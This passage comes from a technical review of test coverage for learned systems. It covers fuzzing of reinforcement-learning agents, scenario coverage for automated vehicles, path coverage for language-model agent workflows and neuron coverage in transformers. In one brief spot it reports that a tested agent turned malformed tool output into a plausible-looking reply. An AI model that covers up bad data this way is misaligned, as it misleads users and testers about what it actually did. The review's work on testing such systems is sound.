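| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
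| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

CureFuzz found the most crashes in four of the five systems. Removing its novelty measure cut the number of crashes it found by 44% to 84%, which is good evidence that novelty helped this particular search.

The comparison with MDPFuzz is less clear, because CureFuzz may have found more crashes partly by running more tests. On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz took 0.97 seconds to process each test, excluding simulation, compared with 0.011 seconds for CureFuzz, so MDPFuzz could run at most about 44,500 tests in 12 hours. Even the version of CureFuzz without novelty found almost three times as many crashes as MDPFuzz on BipedalWalker, although it found fewer than MDPFuzz on the other four systems.

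He and colleagues did not compare the tools with purely random testing. Wan, Li and colleagues (2024) made that comparison for their tool, DRLFuzz, in *Coverage-guided fuzzing for deep reinforcement learning systems*. DRLFuzz generated 60% more failing cases than random search, but the average distance between failing cases, a measure of their variety, was only 4.6% to 14.1% greater.

### Coverage and crashes in the same experiment

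He and colleagues also measured state coverage by dividing each variable into sections. On ACAS Xu, the tests from CureFuzz covered 11% of the cells with 5 sections per variable, 1.2% with 10 and 0.0006% with 100.

CureFuzz generally had the highest coverage and found the most crashes, but coverage was a poor predictor of whether G-Model or MDPFuzz would find more. With five sections per variable, whichever of those two had higher coverage found fewer crashes in four of the five systems. On ACAS Xu, for example, G-Model covered 6.7% of the cells and found 138 crashes, while MDPFuzz covered 5.3% and found 183. For BipedalWalker, the researchers counted types of ground instead of sections.

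Coop Navi is the clearest exception to the idea that wider coverage finds more failures. G-Model found more than twice as many crashes there as CureFuzz, although it covered only about a third as many cells at five sections per variable. G-Model concentrated its tests on agents near the edges of the permitted area, where many crashes evidently occur, while CureFuzz spread its tests more widely.

### Counting different crashes

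Hundreds of crashes may have the same cause. He and colleagues tried to count distinct crashes with the same grid, treating all crashes in one cell as a single type. The result depends heavily on the size of the cells, as the figures for the CARLA agent trained by reinforcement learning show:

| Sections per variable | Types found by MDPFuzz | Types found by CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
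| 10 | 17.8 | 30.2 |
| 100 | 29.8 | 89.4 |

CureFuzz found 11% more types than MDPFuzz on the coarsest grid and three times as many on the finest. On BipedalWalker, all 658 crashes counted as different because no two involved the same sequence of ground types, though the robot may have fallen for the same reason many times.

Retraining gives some information about the causes of crashes. He and colleagues took the crashes from one ACAS Xu search, worked out by hand which actions would have avoided them, and trained the system further on those actions. A new search found 55 crashes of 4 types. They report a 73% reduction, although a drop from the earlier average of 268 to 55 would be about 79%. The improvement suggests that many crashes shared causes that retraining could correct, but the researchers did not identify those causes.

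### Comparing the agent with a better policy

A crash reveals a fault in the policy only if a better policy could have avoided it. He et al. therefore discarded any driving scene that began with a collision. In the walking task, they put flat ground between hurdles so that a robot acting optimally could get past them.

An oracle can also compare policies directly. Steinmetz and colleagues, as summarised by He and colleagues, identify a bug when a better-performing policy is available. Eisenhut and colleagues automated this kind of oracle by searching for a policy that outperforms the one under test.

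In a planning problem, where the effects of each action are known, the alternative can come from a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. For the delivery robot, a planner would find a successful route from each of the five crossings, while the robot's policy fails from all of them. The fifth crossing is the last one from which a successful plan exists, so the turn there made the failure unavoidable. If the robot had started with only enough charge for 700 metres, no plan would have reached the depot, and the oracle would not have attributed the failure to the policy.

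This method needs an accurate model of the environment and enough time to search. A better plan may exist even if the planner does not find one before time runs out. When chance affects the outcome, the oracle has to compare average results, because a single successful run may have been lucky.

Eniser and colleagues compare the agent with itself, so they don't need an alternative policy. They report a bug when the agent fails in an easier situation after succeeding in a harder one. If the delivery robot gets home with charge for 1,000 metres but fails on the same trip with charge for 1,200, perhaps because it takes more detours, the failure was avoidable, since less charge was enough. The tester doesn't need to know the best route, but someone has to specify by hand which situations are easier.

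## Scenario coverage for automated driving

State coverage divides up the numbers that describe an agent's surroundings, such as position and velocity. Testers of automated cars more often count situations that a person would recognise, such as a truck braking ahead in fog. They define a set of these situations, and scenario coverage is the share of the set that the tests include. A tester can calculate it without looking at the car's software.

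Testing with scenarios also avoids impractical amounts of driving. According to *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), gathering statistical evidence of safety from road tests alone would take billions of kilometres. A hundred cars each driving 500 kilometres a day would need 55 years to cover the first billion.

### From an operational design domain to a list

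An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to work in. A company might restrict its cars to motorways, for example, or to daylight.

A scenario describes in numbers how one situation on the road develops over time. For example, a truck 40 metres ahead slows from 80 to 50 kilometres per hour in four seconds. A scenario category describes many scenarios in words, such as "the vehicle ahead slows down". It contains infinitely many scenarios, because the truck could also be 41 metres away, or 41.5. Testers therefore need to count something coarser than single scenarios.

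They can get a finite list by breaking the domain down into attributes and giving each attribute a few values. The international standard ISO 34503 offers a taxonomy for describing domains, and ISO 34504 lists tags that testers can attach to scenarios. A very small domain might look like this:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Road | Motorway, country road, city street, roundabout |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog, snow |
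| Light | Dawn, day, dusk, night |
| Vehicle ahead | Car, truck, bus, motorcycle |
| What it does | Cruises, accelerates, brakes, turns off |

Five attributes with four values each give 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 combinations. Ten more such attributes would raise the number to over a billion.

### Covering every pair of values

Pairwise coverage asks only that every value of one attribute occur at least once with every value of each other attribute. Five attributes form 10 pairs, and each pair of attributes has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 160 requirements. One test covers 10 of them, so full coverage takes at least 16 tests. Sixteen are enough if the tester chooses them well. In this grid, each cell is one test:

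| | Dry | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Dawn, car, cruises | Day, truck, accelerates | Dusk, bus, brakes | Night, motorcycle, turns off |
| Country road | Day, bus, turns off | Dawn, motorcycle, brakes | Night, car, accelerates | Dusk, truck, cruises |
| City street | Dusk, motorcycle, accelerates | Night, bus, cruises | Dawn, truck, turns off | Day, car, brakes |
| Roundabout | Night, truck, brakes | Dusk, car, turns off | Day, motorcycle, cruises | Dawn, bus, accelerates |

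The 16 tests form a grid with one cell for each combination of road and weather. Every light condition, vehicle and action appears exactly once in each row and each column. Any two entries of different kinds, such as "night" and "bus", also appear together in exactly one cell. The tests therefore cover all 160 pairs while using only 1.6% of the 1,024 possible combinations.

Suppose the car fails when a motorcycle brakes at night. The grid includes a motorcycle at night, a motorcycle that brakes and a vehicle that brakes at night, but never all three together. The suite has full pairwise coverage and misses the failure. A stricter tester could require every combination of three values, or of four:

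| Values that must occur together | Requirements | Fewest tests | Share of all 1,024 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 160 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 640 | 64 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 1,280 | 256 | 25% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 100% |

How much pairwise testing helps depends on how many particular values it takes to cause the failure. If it takes two, the grid is certain to contain that pair, while 16 random tests would contain it with a probability of 64%. If it takes three, pairwise testing is hardly better than chance, because the grid contains only a quarter of all such triples and 16 random tests would include any given one with a probability of 22%.

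Some pairs may be infeasible. If the tester adds "tunnel" to the roads, the list grows to 176 pairs, but two of them, tunnel with rain and tunnel with snow, can't occur. The highest possible coverage falls to 174 of 176, or 98.9%. Unlike infeasible neurons, these two pairs are easy to spot by reading the list.

### Two questions about a scenario database

Developers often take their test scenarios from recordings of real traffic. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) asked whether such a collection of scenarios covers all relevant aspects of the operational design domain, and whether it covers everything relevant in the driving data.

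For the first question they count tags. Let N(L, C) be the number of scenarios in category C that have the tag L, and let n be the number that the tester wants of each. Then:

tag coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

The sum runs over every combination of a tag and a category. With two tags, two categories and n = 10, the four counts might be 25, 10, 4 and 0. Each count is capped at 10, so the score is (10 + 10 + 4 + 0) / 40 = 60%. The 15 extra scenarios in the first combination don't make up for the empty one.

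The other three measures address the second question. Time coverage is the share of recorded moments that fall within at least one scenario. Actor coverage is the share of relevant road users that take part in at least one scenario. Actor-over-time coverage also accounts for how long they take part. If a car stays close to the recorded vehicle for 20 seconds and a scenario includes it for 5 of them, the car counts fully towards actor coverage but only 25% towards actor-over-time coverage.

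De Gelder and colleagues tried all four on HighD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each of almost 110,000 vehicles as the one under test, searched the recordings for ten scenario categories, such as another vehicle cutting in, and found more than 200,000 scenarios. They used 18 tags to describe the types, positions, speeds and movements of the surrounding vehicles.

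Tag coverage was 100% at n = 10, meaning each of the 180 combinations of tag and category had at least ten scenarios. The rarest had 12. At n = 100, the published counts give a coverage of about 97%. None of the 18 tags describes weather or lighting, so 100% coverage doesn't show whether the collection includes any rain.

Time coverage was only about 75%. In the remaining quarter of the recorded moments, no surrounding vehicle fitted any of the ten descriptions, or there was no other vehicle. De Gelder and colleagues point out that adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100%. (The "ego vehicle" is the vehicle under test.) This would require no new recordings, and the added category would mostly describe moments when little happens.

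Actor coverage showed where the ten categories were weak. It was 100% for vehicles ahead in the same lane within 10 metres. It dropped when the count also included vehicles in neighbouring lanes, and again when it included vehicles behind, because only one category dealt with a vehicle that might stay behind throughout. A developer could use such a result to decide which categories to add.

Errors in the software that identifies the scenarios can also produce a high score. Time and actor coverage rise if the software reports cut-ins that never happened, and fall if it misses real ones.

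### Which measures can reach 100%

Alexander and colleagues, who proposed "situation coverage" for autonomous robots in 2015, said that a usable measure should give a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven cannot be expressed as a percentage because there is no upper limit. The number of failures found cannot be either, because the total is unknown.

In their 2025 review, de Gelder and colleagues use these conditions to sort the measures proposed for driving. Some of the measures don't give a percentage. For one of them, researchers count the different sequences of manoeuvres in a data set and look for the point where the count levels off, which nobody knows in advance.

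Glasmacher and colleagues proposed measuring scenario coverage as a percentage. They represent each scenario as an ellipsoid in a space of parameters such as speed and deceleration, and divide the volume that all the ellipsoids fill by the volume they could potentially fill. They estimate that potential volume by assuming that coverage grows along a particular curve, which reaches its maximum only with infinite data, so the percentage never quite reaches 100%.

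The coverage measures that can reach 100% all start from a predefined list of states, regions, scenes or tags. A score of 100% means only that the tests covered everything on that list.

One measure in the review applies to written rules rather than situations. Laurent and colleagues assume that a car decides by rules and cost functions with adjustable parameters. A scenario covers a parameter if changing its value by a set amount changes the result of the simulation. In the braking plan, raising the threshold from 3 to 4 metres would make the vehicle brake in a test at 3.5 metres, so that test covers the threshold. A test at 8 metres does not cover it, because the same change would not affect the result. The measure needs parameters with known roles, which a neural network's weights do not have.

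### Weighting scenarios by probability

In a plain list of scenarios, a common situation and a very rare one count equally. *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (Weissensteiner and Stettinger, 2024) extends a method from Graz that weights each test by how often the situation it represents occurs in traffic.

They start from a logical scenario, which is a type of situation with a probability distribution for each of its parameters. The tester divides the range of a parameter X into sections and runs one test value per section. If a section runs from a to b and f is the probability density, the test contributes:

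Pr(a ≤ X ≤ b) = ∫<sub>a</sub><sup>b</sup> f(x) dx

Coverage weighted by probability can be high and still leave out much of the risk. Suppose that when another car cuts in, it leaves a gap below 15 metres in 10% of cases, between 15 and 30 metres in 60%, and above 30 metres in the other 30%. Tests at 22 and 40 metres cover the two larger ranges, which gives a coverage of 90%. The missing 10% are the shortest gaps, which are the most dangerous. A fleet that meets 1,000 cut-ins a day would meet about 100 of them.

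A tester could also claim 100% coverage with a single test by letting it stand for the whole range. To prevent this, Weissensteiner and Stettinger add a second criterion, the variance within the section of the range that each test represents. If every value in a range of width w is equally likely, the variance is w<sup>2</sup>/12. For an obstacle that can be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres away, one test for the whole range leaves a variance of 8.3. Ten tests, one per metre, reduce the variance within each section to 0.083. The method places the tests using k-means clustering, a standard way of grouping similar values, to minimize this variance.

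The method was applied to recorded traffic in two situations at one intersection. Each situation had four parameters: another road user's speed, heading, position across the lane and starting time. Using the recorded distributions instead of treating every value as equally likely cut the number of tests needed for the same weighted variance by 83% in one situation and 76% in the other.

Weissensteiner and Stettinger call the variance a residual risk and suggest that developers weigh it against coverage. In their illustrative rule, where r is the residual risk, coverage must be at least:

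1 − 1 / (250r + 10)

At r = 0.02, the car needs a coverage of 93.3%. Here r measures how coarsely the tests sample the parameters. Its name is easy to misread as the probability of an accident, which Weissensteiner and Stettinger say it is not. They also let the achieved coverage depend on how well the car performs, whereas Weyuker deliberately kept performance out of test adequacy.

The 2025 review notes that the earlier version of this method is limited because it considers each parameter separately. A test suite could include every section of speed and every section of distance without combining a high speed with a short distance.

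### What standards and type-approval rules ask for

The international standard ISO 34505, published in June 2025, sets out a procedure for evaluating scenarios and extending them to test cases (ISO, 2025). A test case includes an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and the expected result, which provides at least part of an oracle. According to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard also describes methods and criteria for judging how well test cases cover the requirements and the operational domain. It applies to vehicles at Level 3 and above, which can do all of the driving in some conditions.

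In the European Union, manufacturers need type approval before they can sell a vehicle model. The regulation on automated driving systems sets parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios and criteria for authorities to assess whether a manufacturer's safety concept addresses those scenarios.

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal for one of the two regulations, lists tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after deployment. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety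 case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs.

Under this approach, the manufacturer has to argue that its scenarios cover enough of the domain. Researchers cannot yet supply a standard target. De Gelder and colleagues (2024) left suitable thresholds to future work, since 100% on all four of their measures is not always practical or necessary. Guidance on interpreting the UN rules was also unfinished in spring 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft that was expected to be restructured and refined for a meeting in September.

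*Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026), a post by the driverless-vehicle company Nuro about validating its operational design domain, shows a synthetic scene that Nuro generated from a plain-language description to fill a gap in coverage. Generating scenes this way makes rare combinations, such as a bus braking in fog, much easier to test, because testers don't have to wait for them to happen on the road. It works only for gaps that somebody has noticed, and the result depends on how realistic the scene is. On another page, Nuro says that its vehicles go through dozens of validation categories before it approves them to operate without a driver.

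### One list for written plans and learned policies

People don't need to know how to code to understand a scenario list. A regulator, a bus driver or a resident can look at the five attributes above and object that cyclists are missing, but nobody could make a comparable objection to a list of 94,059 neurons.

The same list works for any kind of driving software, so a tester can run the 16 scenarios on a written plan and on a neural network and compare the two coverage figures. The list stays valid when developers retrain the network, though they have to run the tests again. Weissensteiner and Stettinger require this independence from the software so that coverage can help compare versions, sensor setups and manufacturers. The UN rules also avoid favouring one design, and the vehicle safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir calls them "technology neutral" in University of Warwick's *First-ever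 global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

The same scenario coverage gives stronger evidence about a written plan than about a neural network policy. Each scenario in the list stands for a range of distances and speeds, and a tester can find where the decision changes within that range by reading the plan, but not by reading the network.

The braking network from earlier shows the difference. If the distances from 0 to 10 metres are divided into ten sections and the middle of each is tested, at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5 metres, the network passes all ten tests and coverage is 100%, with or without weights for probability. It still brakes wrongly beyond 9.67 metres, about 3% of the range. Weissensteiner and Stettinger acknowledge that dividing up any continuous parameter risks this kind of gap. They also cite work by Mori and colleagues on perception in driving systems,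 which found that some ways of choosing discrete scenarios cannot support a sufficient safety argument.

### Situations missing from the list

A coverage figure depends on which conditions the taxonomy includes. If the 16 tests included no fog or snow, they could cover at most 128 of the 160 pairs, or 80%. A tester who removed fog and snow from the taxonomy could report 100% for the same tests. Removing them is sometimes legitimate, because a company may decide that its cars will not drive in fog or snow. The car then needs a reliable way to recognise those conditions and stop, and that behaviour needs tests too.

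Very broad categories have the same effect. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of a list with two entries, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road". This list would cover every moment of any recording, even if the scenarios left out the path of a relevant car.

The 2025 review distinguishes coverage, or how much of the domain the scenarios span, from completeness, or whether each scenario description contains everything relevant. If a car's cameras react differently to a white truck and a red one, a description that omits the truck's colour is incomplete. A tester might run that scenario once with a red truck and mark it as tested. The review found completeness to be the least studied of the six kinds of scenario measure it examined, and researchers have no agreed definition of it.

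The hardest situations to cover are those that nobody has thought of. Developers cannot fully describe public roads when they design a car, and the roads keep changing, which Weissensteiner and Stettinger call the open-context problem. Most scenario lists drawn up in 2010 would have omitted electric scooters, and coverage measured against those lists would not have fallen when scooters arrived on the roads.

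A car's target operational domain is the set of conditions it will actually meet. De Gelder and colleagues leave it to future research to measure how much of this domain falls within the conditions the car was designed for. Recorded traffic helps because it can contain situations that no expert would list. Time and actor coverage can then identify moments and vehicles that fit no category, but only in the recorded data.

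### Does higher scenario coverage find more failures?

There is very little evidence on whether scenario coverage is related to the number of bugs that tests find. One positive result comes from *Towards Reliable AI*, in which Neelofar and Aleti (2024) proposed measures called "test suite instance space adequacy" (TISA). The method places simulated driving tests on a two-dimensional map according to their features, then measures how varied the tests are and how much of the map they cover. Neelofar and Aleti reported a strong correlation between these measures and the number of bugs found.

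A map of this kind differs from a list of road types and weather, so the result may not carry over to tag or pairwise coverage. As with ordinary programs, the correlation supports coverage only if it holds among test suites of equal size.

Most other work in this area does not address this question. The HighD experiment measured a collection of scenarios recorded from human traffic, none of which involved an automated system driving. The intersection example measured how many tests a developer could skip, but not how many failures the remaining tests would expose. The 2025 review lists validation of the measures among the gaps in the field.

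Researchers could run a direct experiment in simulation. They could build many suites of, say, 100 scenarios each that differ in pairwise coverage, run them all on the same driving system, and group the failures by cause.

A guided search for the scenarios in which a particular car does worst can find failures faster than coverage testing. Weissensteiner and Stettinger distinguish the two methods and recommend guided searches during development. But a guided search concentrates on a few bad regions of the domain, and its results do not show how the car performs in the rest.

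## Path coverage for language-model agents

Some systems, such as language-model agents, combine a written plan with a learned policy. The model, a neural network trained on text, reads a request and chooses the next step. Programmers supply its tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up a flight or changing a booking, and often a workflow that limits which tools it may use at each stage.

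OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building language-model agents, includes an example airline workflow. Its three agents each run a language model with different instructions. A triage agent receives every request and hands it to an FAQ agent, which can look up answers, or to a seat-booking agent, which can change a seat. Both of these agents can hand the conversation back to the triage agent.

### Listing the paths in a workflow graph

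The agents and handoffs form a graph, so a tester can list paths through it, as for a BDI agent. But the specialists can return a conversation to triage, so the tester must choose a maximum depth to keep the list finite. The triage agent has two possible handoffs and each specialist has one. If a conversation can end at any agent, the counts are:

| Most handoffs allowed | Paths |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
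| 5 | 21 |
| 10 | 125 |
| 20 | 4,093 |

A test suite that covers all 21 paths with up to five handoffs has 100% coverage at that depth, but only 17% if the tester allows up to ten. Including tool calls would make the list of paths longer. The programmers permit every path on the list, but the model may almost never take some of them, such as one that sends a customer back and forth ten times.

### Covering every connection

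*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) avoids this growth by counting the parts of the graph instead of its paths. Its test requirements are the agents, the tools each agent may use, the tools each must not use, and the handoffs. The airline workflow has 3 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 13 requirements, however long the conversations become.

Meeting a coverage requirement is harder for a language-model agent than for ordinary code, where a tester can read a condition and work out an input that satisfies it. Kahani and Bagherzadeh had a language model write a customer message for each requirement, ran the message, and let the model revise it if the required step did not occur, up to a total of five attempts. In one workflow, a general assistant should have passed Spanish speakers to a Spanish-language agent. The assistant answered the first three messages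 itself and made the handoff only on the fourth, which explicitly mentioned connecting the customer to someone else.

Across ten workflows, the tests triggered 45 of 65 permitted tool uses (69%) and 31 of 41 handoffs (76%). They mostly missed steps that were two or more handoffs from the start, or that belonged to specialists with overlapping roles. One investment workflow accounted for 11 of the 20 missed tool uses. Many of those 11 were infeasible requirements because they were handoffs that the extraction software had listed as tools and that the test software could not call.

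Forbidden tools need deliberate tests, because an agent that never calls one may have had no reason to. The researchers therefore tried to provoke such calls. Agents attempted them in some workflows but not in others.

The same message can lead a language model down different paths on different runs, a problem that rarely arises when measuring branch coverage of an ordinary program. If a message triggers a handoff 20% of the time, five attempts have a 67% chance of triggering it at least once. The handoff would then count as covered, although the next run of the same test would probably miss it. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each evaluation once, using the small model GPT-4.1 mini, so their figures show that the method is feasible but not how reliably it works.

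Their tests also show that covering a connection says little about whether the answer is correct. When they made a tool return malformed data, the agent sometimes turned it into a plausible-looking reply. The test still passed because its oracle checked only that the agent had tried the tool, had not crashed, and had given a substantial reply without exposing the raw error message.

### Estimating the number of paths

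Many agents have no workflow graph and let the model choose freely among the tools. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a coverage measure for both kinds. A decision path is the sequence of action-tool pairs in one run, where an action is reasoning, calling a tool or responding. For example, an agent might reason, call the flight lookup, call the seat-change tool and respond. Then:

path coverage = distinct paths observed / estimated number of paths

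If the agent has an explicit graph, the tester can list its paths up to a chosen depth. Otherwise Bhardwaj uses Chao1, an estimator from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species live in an area from the ones they have seen. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more to find. For d distinct paths, of which f<sub>1</sub> occurred once and f<sub>2</sub> occurred twice, the estimated total is:

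d + f<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> / (2f<sub>2</sub>)

Suppose the tests produce 40 distinct paths, 20 of them once and 5 of them twice. The estimate is 40 + 400/10 = 80 paths, so coverage is 50%. One more run can move this figure in either direction:

| Next run | Distinct paths | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 5 | 80 | 50% |
| Repeats a path seen once | 40 | 19 | 6 | 70.1 | 57% |
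| Repeats a path seen twice | 40 | 20 | 4 | 90 | 44% |
| Takes a new path | 41 | 21 | 5 | 85.1 | 48% |

Under this measure, discovering a new path lowers coverage, while repeating a path can raise it. The measure is therefore not monotonic, which is one of the properties that Kim and colleagues require, although it does not depend on the order of the runs. Bhardwaj acknowledges that a new path can lower coverage and argues that the effect fades as tests accumulate. The formula also divides by zero when no path has occurred exactly twice.

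Bhardwaj suggests saving money by calculating coverage from records of earlier runs, and says this gives a lower bound on the coverage that unlimited testing could achieve. The proof relies on coverage never falling as runs are added, but path coverage can fall.

### Why Chao1 tends to overstate coverage

Chao1 estimates a lower bound on the total number of paths. If a path should occur λ times on average in a test suite, the chance of never seeing it is about e<sup>−λ</sup>. The chance of seeing it once is λe<sup>−λ</sup>, and twice λ<sup>2</sup>e<sup>−λ</sup>/2. Adding these up over all paths gives the expected numbers of paths seen zero times, once and twice, which I write as F<sub>0</sub>, F<sub>1</sub> and F<sub>2</sub>. A standard result, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, then gives:

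F<sub>0</sub> ≥ F<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> / (2F<sub>2</sub>)

The two sides are equal only if every path is equally likely. When some paths are much rarer than others, the estimate is too low and coverage looks too high.

Chao1 can greatly underestimate the number of paths an agent can take. An agent might have 45 common paths, each taken in 2% of runs, and 1,000 rare ones, each taken in 0.01% of runs. A hundred runs would reveal about 49 distinct paths on average, with 22 seen once and 12 seen twice. Chao1 would estimate a total of about 69 paths and coverage of 71%. The true total is 1,045, so the tests would have covered less than 5% of the paths.

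The same counts are much better for estimating the probability that the next run will take an unseen path. The Good-Turing estimate, another standard formula, divides the number of paths seen once by the number of runs. Here it gives 22/100, or 22%, which is correct for this agent.

### Model updates and tool arguments

Chao1 assumes that the agent's probability of taking each path stays the same across all runs. A new version of the language model can change these probabilities, even if the tools and instructions are unchanged. The new version might take a path for 30% of requests that the old version took only once in 200 tests, and the path would still count as covered because of that one run. A tester who pooled runs from both versions would also count paths that the new version no longer takes, so each version needs its own runs and estimate.

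Another weakness is that a decision path records which tools the agent called but not the arguments it passed. Two runs that both look up an order and issue a refund count as the same path, even if one refunds $20 and the other $2,000. One test per path is therefore not enough here, although it was enough to show what the written braking plan would do.

Bhardwaj partly addresses this with boundary coverage, which measures whether the tests have called each tool with values near the lowest and highest that each parameter allows. The tests could still miss a mid-sized refund to the wrong customer.

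The definition can also assign different paths to runs that do the same thing. An extra reasoning step creates a new path even if the agent then calls the same tools with the same arguments. The number of paths therefore depends partly on how the software divides the model's reasoning into steps.

Path and boundary coverage are two of five measures that Bhardwaj combines into an overall score. The others are the share of tools used, the share of intended language models tested, and a state measure that approaches 100% without reaching it. The score is the geometric mean of the five measures (the fifth root of their product), so a zero on any measure makes the score zero. Measures of 100%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 25% give a score of about 50%.

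### What the AgentAssay experiments measured

Bhardwaj tested agents for shopping, customer support and programming with five language models, in 7,605 runs that cost $227. In the first 5,250 runs, Bhardwaj measured how much the models varied. Average output ranged from 106 to 561 tokens (words or parts of words) per run, and average time ranged from 0.6 to 12.9 seconds. One of the seven experimental configurations was for coverage analysis, but the results include no coverage scores.

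The other main experiment compared ways of checking whether an agent's behaviour had changed. A fixed plan used 100 runs per check, while a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, needed 22. Both measured only how often the agent passed, and neither detected any change, because every agent passed every time.

Bhardwaj also summarised each run as a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, including the mix of tools, the number of steps and the length of the output. Comparing fingerprints detected a change in 86% of checks according to the main results table, though the text elsewhere gives 79%. The description of the experiment does not identify any change to the agents, so it is hard to tell how many of these detections were false alarms.

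The experiments do not test whether path coverage helps to find faults. The paper states that higher coverage goes with a higher chance of finding them and says this will be checked empirically, but the experiments do not compare test suites with different coverage. The second experiment had a pass rate of 100%, so it produced no failures to use in such a comparison. The paper also calls the link between coverage and fault detection well established for ordinary software, but the evidence is mixed. Experiments with deliberately introduced defects were still in preparation.

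### Neuron coverage in language models

Researchers can also apply neuron coverage and its successors to the language model itself. Ren, Song and colleagues did this in *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026) for models including BERT, T5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. All are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

A transformer calculates a separate output for each neuron at every token, so the researchers averaged each neuron's outputs over the whole text. Averaging keeps the calculation manageable but can hide a brief response. A neuron that outputs 0.9 for one token and 0 for 19 others averages 0.045, well below their lowest threshold of 0.25.

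Because of the size of these models, Ren and colleagues left out path measures, sign-sign coverage and combinations of neurons within a layer. They kept seven measures, including neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and two versions of NLC.

To test whether coverage responds to errors, they started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly. They then added either 5,000 slightly altered copies that it still got right or 5,000 that it got wrong. The two enlarged suites were the same size, which removes the advantage that larger suites had in earlier studies. These are some of the increases for models such as Llama-2 that generate text one token at a time:

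| Measure | Increase from harmless changes | Increase from changes that caused errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (t = 0.75) | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
| k-multisection coverage (k = 100) | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 21.6 points | 22.1 points |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 points | 22.6 points |

The model answered all 10,000 texts in one suite correctly and half of those in the other incorrectly, yet coverage differed by only about 0.3 percentage points on average across all the measures and types of model. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to be of much practical use. The original version of NLC fell when either set of texts was added, as one would expect from Kim and colleagues' critique.

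The measures were better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues report that in 26 of 33 configurations coverage reflected how widely the texts were spread, and in 30 it reflected how evenly they were divided among categories. Using coverage to guide the generation of new tests produced only slightly more errors.

These experiments covered tasks such as classifying news and translating sentences, without tools or workflows, so they do not show whether neuron coverage would help test an agent. Measuring neuron coverage also requires access to the model's internal outputs, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally provide, whereas a tester can calculate decision-path coverage from a log of the agent's actions.
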